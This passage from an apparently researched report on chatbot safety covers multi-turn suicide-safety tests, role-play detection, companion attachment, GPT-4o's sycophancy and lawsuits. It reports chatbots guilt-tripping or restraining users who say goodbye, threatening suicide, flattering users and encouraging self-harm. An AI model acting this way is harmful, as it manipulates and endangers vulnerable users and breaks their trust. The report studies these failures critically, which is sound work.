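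Anthropic's September 2026 results show how much a test of single messages can leave out. To test longer conversations, its experts described a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if Claude behaved appropriately throughout. The table gives the scores for suicide and self-harm, with margins of error in percentage points.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
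|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The scores drop partly because a longer conversation has more chances for a mistake. If each reply independently had a 99% chance of being appropriate, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 61% chance of containing no mistake. The long test is also stricter, since Claude has to provide suitable support as well as avoid harmful instructions. For both reasons, the scores do not prove that each reply gets worse over time. Even so, one bad reply late in a conversation can matter more to the user than dozens of good ones.

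The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, and Anthropic has changed its tests too much to compare these scores with the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored in 2025. The effect of the system prompt is much clearer. Fable 5.1 scored 60% without one and 94% with the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai. Companies that build on the model do not get those instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

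In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, it reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread across separate chats. It did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

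Long conversations are occasionally a problem for general-purpose assistants, but they are normal for companions because a user may talk to the same one for years. A companion company therefore needs tests at least as long as its typical conversations.

### Why fiction makes detection harder

In a role-play, a message about wanting to die may be a line of dialogue, an account of the user's own feelings, or both, since people can use a character to say things they find hard to say as themselves. A classifier can use only the text to tell these apart, and a company that flags every dark scene will interrupt many writers who are safe.

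The model writing the reply may also treat a real disclosure as part of the story and answer in character. Anthropic's reviewers found that recent Claude models were somewhat susceptible to harmful requests framed as fiction or role-play, and that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Companion apps make this problem harder because the system prompt tells the model to maintain a persona and almost every conversation includes some fiction.

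Asking the user directly can resolve the ambiguity, but only if the character is allowed to step out of the story. Chai's substitute model does this by replacing the character's reply. The user gets a clear response, but a false alarm from the classifier interrupts the scene needlessly.

Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, deliberately flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as well as personal disclosures, and a banner appears outside the conversation. A novelist can dismiss it and keep writing, while someone using the story to talk about themselves gets a way to reach a person. Companion companies could do the same without having to work out which users are writing about themselves. Even a banner triggered by a crude list of terms would have directed some Nomi and Chub AI users to a helpline, which neither company did in 2025.

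## Emotional attachment and long use

A person can come to depend on a chatbot without being in crisis. Crisis safeguards detect signs of danger, so they are unlikely to flag someone who chats contentedly for hours every night and has stopped seeing friends. Companies also have less reason to prevent this attachment, because it is a large part of what companion apps sell and many users value it.

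### Design choices that build attachment

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some used Replika, Nomi or Character.AI, but others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

Memory lets each conversation build on the last. One participant said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, it felt as if he cared about her. When a December 2020 update wiped Replika companions' accumulated history, users reacted with grief rather than annoyance, according to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026). Assistants have memory too, and Altman has argued that improving it now matters more than improving reasoning, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026).

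When a chatbot claims to have feelings, it can lead the user to look after it. For example, when a 24-year-old told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He then asked what was worrying it.

Some companions also send messages first, which brings users back when they had not planned to open the app. A Character.AI user got notifications while visiting her boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

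Companies can charge for intimacy directly. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika's $19.99 monthly subscription included voice calls and the option to make the companion a partner or spouse. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with it. A company that charges a flat subscription makes more money when fewer customers cancel, whereas advertising pays more for every extra minute of use.

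In extreme cases, a companion may plead with the user to stay. One Character.AI character threatened suicide when a participant tried to end the relationship. Another user had created that character and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so it is hard to say how much of the behaviour the company designed. Chen and Hiniker see a commercial motive in such behaviour, but a model trained on human writing could produce jealousy and neediness without being designed to. Their sample is also too small and too heavily drawn from online communities to show how common the behaviour is.

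### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured one kind of persuasion on a larger scale. They first found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations with three chatbots included a goodbye. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so the most engaged users were the most likely to announce that they were leaving.

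They then tested how six apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and checked each reply for tactics such as guilt, a hint of something worth staying for, or a refusal to let the user go.

The replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Chai's low figure is surprising because Chai has openly selected its chatbots' replies for engagement. However, the Chai replies came through its API, so people using the app may have had a different experience.

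The replies classed as manipulative also varied widely. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say. About 13% described physically restraining the user or otherwise refusing to let them leave.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. The table shows what they did on average.

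| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

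Every tactic kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed the conversation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger made people write more in response to all five. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

In another of the experiments, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others, so a company that uses them to prolong a conversation briefly may lose customers. But these participants had talked to the companion for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to it for a year may find it harder to leave.

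The researchers did not test any assistants, so their results can't show whether the labs do better. The fault seems easy to fix. A company can test its companions with a few hundred goodbyes before each release, and Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

### What the evidence shows about loneliness

People use assistants for company much less often than for other things. In an OpenAI study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Anthropic's research on Claude as evidence that social use is a small fraction of the total.

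A small share of messages can still involve many people. Of the 625 ChatGPT users that Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited, about 80% had used AI for social purposes at some time. Sources also disagree about whether such use is rare. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that put erotic and romantic role-play near the top of ChatGPT's uses. The findings may differ because the researchers collected conversations from different groups of users.

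Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly in person. A stranger is a lower standard than a friend, but many lonely people have nobody else to talk to at that moment.

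Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the largest trial of longer use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

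On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change. People who spent more time chatting each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this correlation may exist because people whose lives were getting worse chatted more.

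The comparisons between randomly assigned groups gave less expected results. For the same amount of use, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than discussing topics they chose freely. A warm manner and personal topics therefore did not produce dependence by themselves, at least at low levels of use. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, while Character.AI reported roughly 120 minutes a day for its users.

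Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI. They randomly assigned some to stop for two weeks and the others for one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants on their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey.

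Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. So an assistant may make people a little lonelier just by answering questions they would have asked someone else, even if it doesn't flirt or claim to have feelings. However, participants knew they had given up ChatGPT and may have made a special effort to see people. Their general wellbeing did not improve measurably.

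The best long-term evidence on a companion app is weaker on cause and effect. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later. Continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, mostly because heavy users spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and then turned to the chatbot.

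Together, these studies make it plausible that a companion chatbot can comfort someone in the short term and still leave them with a little less human contact over a year. No trial has yet followed the heaviest users, so the studies do not establish how large the harm is for them.

### Limits on attachment

Companies have tried to limit both how long people use a chatbot and how human it seems. Character.AI notified minors after an hour on the app, and later closed open-ended chat to them. According to Constantin, OpenAI gives teenagers more frequent break reminders than adults, and tells them in those reminders that they are talking to an AI and can take their time to reply. Reminders leave the decision to the user, which is a good reason to prefer them for adults, but they will do less if the companion then responds with pleas to stay.

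Time limits may also miss some of the problem. In the trial that paid people to stop using AI, the benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they usually spent on ChatGPT each day.

OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT goes further by banning romantic language and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings, to avoid "blurring the line" between a tool and a relationship. This rule addresses a cause of attachment rather than the hours spent. But it doesn't cover adults, so it would not have applied to the 24-year-old whose ChatGPT companion expressed worry about losing him. A companion company such as Replika, whose slogan is "The AI companion who cares", could hardly adopt the rule for adults without giving up its product.

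Training a model not to flatter people is harder than adding a reminder, since users often like the flattery.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Attachment to ChatGPT seems to have grown with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts on the ChatGPT forum about emotional support and attachment began to rise soon after, long before the subject drew public attention.

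On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery under control. Like the engagement training at Chai and Meta, the new reward favoured answers that pleased people in the moment.

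OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. By then, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

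OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let faults in a model's personality block a launch, even when user ratings are good. It also acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A single training decision had affected hundreds of millions of people, but OpenAI reversed it within days and explained what had gone wrong in more detail than companion companies usually do.

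Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after the faulty update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, one student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. But they show that people can form such attachments to a product sold as an assistant.

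### How companies take a companion away

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the August protest and retired it again six months later. The table compares both withdrawals with Replika's removal of erotic role-play.

| Withdrawal | Notice | What users still had | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | The same companion, which now refused sexual role-play | After seven weeks, for people who had joined before February |
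| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Announced as it happened | ChatGPT with GPT-5 | Within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | ChatGPT with newer models and settings for warmth | None |

Luka, the company that makes Replika, removed sexual roleplay from the app worldwide after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Companions that had engaged with sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject", which many users experienced as rejection by a partner.

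De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared 12,793 posts on Replika forums from before and after the change. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and the share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321, so some of the anger came from customers who had lost something they paid for.

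OpenAI prepared its users better the second time it withdrew GPT-4o. In its notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back partly because people preferred its warmth, and had since given newer models more personality. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that may still be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million users. In the notice, OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating" for some but offered no support to people who had treated the model as a companion. GPT-4o stayed available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so another business could still build a companion on it.

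The broadest evidence on sudden loss comes from Do and colleagues, who collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew a companion, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of them. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the change. The reaction was generally worse when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave them no help with the transition.

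These results probably overstate the harm of a typical change. Except where users lost the companion completely, Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction. They also measured public posts, which can change because different people start posting. Even so, the companies did little to prepare users. They gave no adequate warning in 20 of the 30 cases, and in 22 they provided no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

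Advance warning and the option to return to the old version can both reduce the harm. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, advance warning made people feel the loss of a chatbot less, especially if they were strongly attached. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Their expected mourning averaged 51 on a scale of 0 to 100, or 39 if the company let them go back to the old version. Users whose companion had not changed averaged 8.

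Letting users go back to an old version can put them at risk if it is less safe than the new one. Half of the 30 changes were at least partly for safety or to comply with outside rules, and clinicians had judged GPT-4o's replies in sensitive conversations to be worse than GPT-5's. Keeping an old model available until a clear end date seems a reasonable compromise when its faults are minor. If the faults are serious, the company has to withdraw the model quickly, but it can still let people save their conversations and tell them where to find support.

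## Deaths, injuries and lawsuits

No court has found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), an app maker's summary of court records up to 25 October 2026. The companies have settled some cases and are fighting others, so most of the public record is allegations that no jury has heard. These allegations still help compare the companies, because most are about a specific safeguard that supposedly failed.

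### The Belgian death linked to Chai

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. He had become desperate about climate change. In messages his widow shared, Eliza appeared to encourage his thoughts of dying instead of directing him to help. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

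Chai's co-founders told the news site Vice that they had quickly added a feature to show a supportive message in such conversations. They also took unusually clear responsibility for their fine-tuning, saying it would be wrong to blame the developer of the underlying open-weight model because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional and engaging. But more than two years later, eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm, though Chai's own account contradicts this.

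The case does not appear to have reached a court. The public evidence is one family's account and some of the messages, and the man was already very anxious before he began talking to Eliza.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarises her allegations. Sewell had highly sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and a chatbot encouraged him to give it all his attention. Within about two months of him starting to use the app, his parents noticed he had become withdrawn. When he began to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot allegedly echoed them, and he was messaging it shortly before he died.

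Garcia's suit named Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It alleged, among other things, that the app was a defective product that lacked age verification and adequate tools for reporting problems.

The defendants argued mainly that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, and that the app was not a "product" under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing services to it did not make Google responsible for the harm.

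On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, but she dismissed Alphabet as a defendant and rejected a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had harmed Sewell.

Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point. She did not rule that chatbots have no free speech protection, and the company could still argue the question again with more evidence.

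Conway also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Moen quotes the order. A missing age check is a defect in the app. A cruel remark by a character is harder to classify, because it is an expression, but a family could argue that the company should have filtered it. On this reasoning, a company faces more legal risk for leaving out a safeguard than for the views its characters express. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

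The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. On 15 October Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The court record does not include the terms of the settlement. No court will now decide in this case whether the app contributed to Sewell's death or whether its replies were speech.

### Other families' suits against Character.AI

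Garcia's settlement was part of a wider one in which the companies and founders settled three other suits brought by families. The plaintiffs dismissed those suits in October 2026 too.

One of these suits, filed in Colorado in September 2025, concerned 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023. The suit alleges that characters had sexual conversations with her and that she told one of them she planned to write a suicide letter. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, *60 Minutes* reported that she had mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, and that the app neither alerted her parents nor tried to get her help. If that is accurate, a simple keyword list could have detected many of the messages.

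In Texas, two families sued over injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) describes one family's allegations that chatbots encouraged an autistic 17-year-old to harm himself and turned him against his parents. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said her son had developed daily panic attacks, stopped eating, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. She found what she believed was the cause only when she looked through his phone. She also said Character.AI had tried to move her case to arbitration, a private process that usually keeps the evidence and the result from the public.

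### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated suits

The best-known case against a frontier lab concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Torney (2025) told senators on behalf of Common Sense Media, in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, that Adam first used ChatGPT for his education. His conversations gradually moved from college majors and careers to emotional support and the meaning of life. He repeatedly confided in ChatGPT while in crisis, and it kept discussing suicide with him instead of trying to redirect him.

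According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. The alleged failure was in responding to the flags rather than in detecting the messages. Torney argues that OpenAI should have had a way to contact Adam's family, since he used the paid version and the company had his payment details. But payment details alone would not tell OpenAI whom it could safely contact. OpenAI has since introduced parental alerts and a Trusted Contact feature, which address this by having people link accounts or name a contact in advance.

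In its answer to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use, including a rule that users under 18 need a parent's permission. The referrals are relevant to how well the safeguards worked, but a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline many times and still say something harmful in the next reply. The argument about terms is weaker, because a company that knows some teenagers ignore its rules can't rely on those rules to protect them.

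OpenAI had also acknowledged, when the family sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This supports part of the family's account of how the product could fail, but it does not establish what caused Adam's death.

On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, added four complaints against OpenAI to the dozen it had already filed with other lawyers in California's state courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California has coordinated many of the earlier cases in one proceeding so that a single judge can deal with the questions they share, and the group expects the four new cases to join it. A separate proposed class action, filed on 13 October on behalf of a mother and her two children, concerns OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

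### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. The state brings five claims, including deceptive business practices, misuse of children's data and unjust enrichment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). It wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits from the alleged practices, and a court order to stop those practices. Coleman says tens of thousands of people in Kentucky, including thousands of minors, actively use Character.AI, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026).

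The first public version had large passages blacked out, including most of its example conversations and some figures about users. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reported several examples from that version, all from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve themselves. Another encouraged self-harm in a user who was considering it.

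The most telling internal record may be a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the user told the company directly about a serious failure seven months before it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. The email does not show how the company responded, but later that year the company confirmed hundreds of user reports about self-harm.

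Kentucky also alleges that Character Technologies tracked its American users by age group, with separate figures for declared minors and children under 13. Such tracking would mean that the company knew about at least the children who had given their real age.

Horwitz notes that it is not known how these conversations came about, and the filing does not give the age of everyone involved, although it alleges that at least some were children. A few conversations are also little evidence of how often such replies occurred on a service with about 20 million monthly users. But they took place after Character.AI launched its version for teenagers in 2024, so they are harder to dismiss as problems the company had already fixed. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. One reporter's attempt is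 weak evidence that the fault is gone, and it can't show what the app did in 2025.

Kentucky's argument that the founders knew about the risks relies more on public statements. Shazeer and de Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google did not release at the time because of unresolved safety concerns. In a 2023 interview quoted in the complaint, Shazeer said that large companies worried about launching products that could "say anything", and that a startup could move faster. Kentucky alleges that the founders then launched Character.AI in September 2022 without finishing safety work they had endorsed in a research paper that February. The interview is good evidence that they valued speed, but it is less clear that they foresaw the specific harms alleged in the complaint.

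The state also disputes that the later restrictions solved the problem. It says children can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that the Stories feature offered to minors depicts explicit relationships and violence. After Character.AI announced its changes, researchers for *60 Minutes* logged in with a false age and could click past a suicide help message and continue the conversation.

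Another dispute concerns liability for user-made characters. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Kentucky argues that this protection does not apply because the company's own model writes the replies. The argument seems convincing for a conversation with a chatbot, since the person who wrote the character usually had no part in the reply, but less so for harmful instructions that a user put in the character's description.

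Character.AI has said it prioritises its users' safety, but it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the unredacted filing. Google, which is not a defendant in Kentucky's suit, said it played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the allegations. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections for children and users' data in any sale of Character.AI, which is bankrupt, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

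### The state suits against OpenAI

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presented Kentucky's case as a model for other states, and later suits against OpenAI make many similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and broke state laws on consumer protection and children's online safety.

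The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The states point to the company's nonprofit origins, which they say it has largely abandoned, and to an unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app are misleading. The ratings are based on the developer's own answers to the app store, so a court may have to decide whether a wrong answer to the store also deceives parents.

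The states' second allegation is that OpenAI manipulated users, keeping them talking and making them dependent through models that flattered them and imitated human emotion. OpenAI's published account of how a 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic may help the states show that the behaviour existed. But the account describes a training mistake that OpenAI reversed within days, while the states allege a commercial strategy.

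The third allegation is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Kentucky makes a similar claim about Character.AI, including that the company used people's data to tune its model without their consent.

The suits cover much more than companionship, which is one reason not to treat each one as evidence about emotional support. Bernard and Hendrix list alleged harms such as dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, encouragement of delusions and damage to critical thinking. They also describe claims about AI agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested such agents.

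When the states sue over false safety claims, they generally have to prove that the company misled consumers, but not that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. This approach may also help them against a free speech defence, because the law protects misleading advertising less than other speech. A company can respond that a phrase such as "top priority" is too vague to be false, so the states' case should be stronger where OpenAI made a specific promise that a court can compare with the product.

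As of 25 October no court had ruled on the suits by Florida or the states that sued on 14 October, according to Moen. OpenAI did not immediately respond when the *Texas Tribune* asked about the Texas suit.

### The allegations by safeguard

The table groups the main allegations by safeguard. The Character.AI column combines the families' suits with Kentucky's, and the OpenAI column combines the Raine case with the eight state suits.

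| Safeguard | Alleged failure at Character.AI | Alleged failure at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | Accepted any birth date until late 2025; children can still get past the newer checks | Did too little to find out which users were children |
| Crisis response | Did not notify parents or get help after repeated disclosures; chatbots encouraged self-harm | Flagged messages about self-harm but alerted nobody |
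| Sexual content | Characters had sexual conversations with children aged 13 and 14 | Not among the main allegations |
| Long chats | Characters encouraged attachment and isolation over months | ChatGPT kept discussing suicide as a teenager came to rely on it; flattery built dependence |
| Marketing | Promised that children's safety was a "top priority" | Called its products safe, trustworthy and reliable |

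The allegations differ most clearly on sexual content, which fits Common Sense Media's test results for ChatGPT and the companion apps. They are much more alike on crisis response and long conversations. A lab with far more money and staff than Character.AI faces some of the same complaints, so resources alone may not have been enough to prevent these failures.

### Why counts of lawsuits cannot rank the companies

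Plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI over two days in October 2026. Chub AI and Nomi have attracted far less legal attention, but this difference does not establish that ChatGPT is more dangerous than either.

Raw counts of deaths or lawsuits are a poor way to compare the companies because their user numbers differ so much. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would die by suicide in a year, along with about 1,800 of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users at the time, even if neither product had any effect. Some of those people would have told the chatbot how they felt. The real rates will differ because neither group of users is a random sample of the world's population, but ChatGPT would probably still appear in many more deaths.

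Dividing cases by users would improve the comparison only a little. Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on the app, so a rate per user and a rate per hour could rank the companies differently. Companion apps may also attract more people who are already vulnerable, as eSafety's survey suggests for children. A higher death rate could therefore reflect who uses the product as well as how it behaves.

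The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of incidents, because some incidents appear in more than one complaint. The eight state suits against OpenAI share much of the same text, and Kentucky's complaint describes the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta, over which their families had already sued.

Other incidents never become public. Before a family can sue, it has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered and find a lawyer who will take the case. Lawyers have more reason to sue OpenAI or Google than a company with seven employees, which may be unable to pay damages. Arbitration and confidential settlements keep more evidence from the public. A lab that publishes its faults can also make itself easier to sue. The states' complaints, for example, cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident with its AI agents.

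Safety tests and lawsuits can give very different impressions of how safe a company's chatbot is. According to Torney, Common Sense Media found in August 2025 that Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations that clearly involved self-harm or suicide. Yet the best-known suits over deaths are against Character.AI and OpenAI. Lawsuits also take time, so the count for 2026 partly reflects products that the companies have since changed or withdrawn.

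Even a complete list of deaths would not establish whether chatbots caused them. Suicide usually has several causes, and people already in distress may turn to a chatbot because of it. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone's suicide, but not whether that person would have lived without the chatbot. Court records also omit any lives these products have saved, because nobody files a lawsuit when a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline.

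Individual cases are much better evidence of whether safeguards worked than of how often harm occurs. If Juliana Peralta told a chatbot 55 times that she intended to kill herself and the company did nothing, its crisis response failed, whatever else contributed to her death. OpenAI's crisis response also failed if the company flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages and alerted nobody. A court could establish either fact from the company's records without deciding how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

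## Laws and regulators

People usually sue over a company's safeguards after somebody has been hurt, but several governments now require safeguards in advance. Whether these rules cover ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika and Nomi depends mostly on how each law defines the product.

### Which chatbots the definitions cover

SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

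SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than how the company markets it. An assistant that remembers earlier chats and can comfort a lonely person seems to qualify, even if most people use it to write code. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance, but ChatGPT and Claude clearly have other uses.

*Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong's (2026) analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum is less certain in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because companies and courts could disagree about what counts as a sustained relationship. For instance, a lab could argue that an assistant with its memory switched off can't sustain one.

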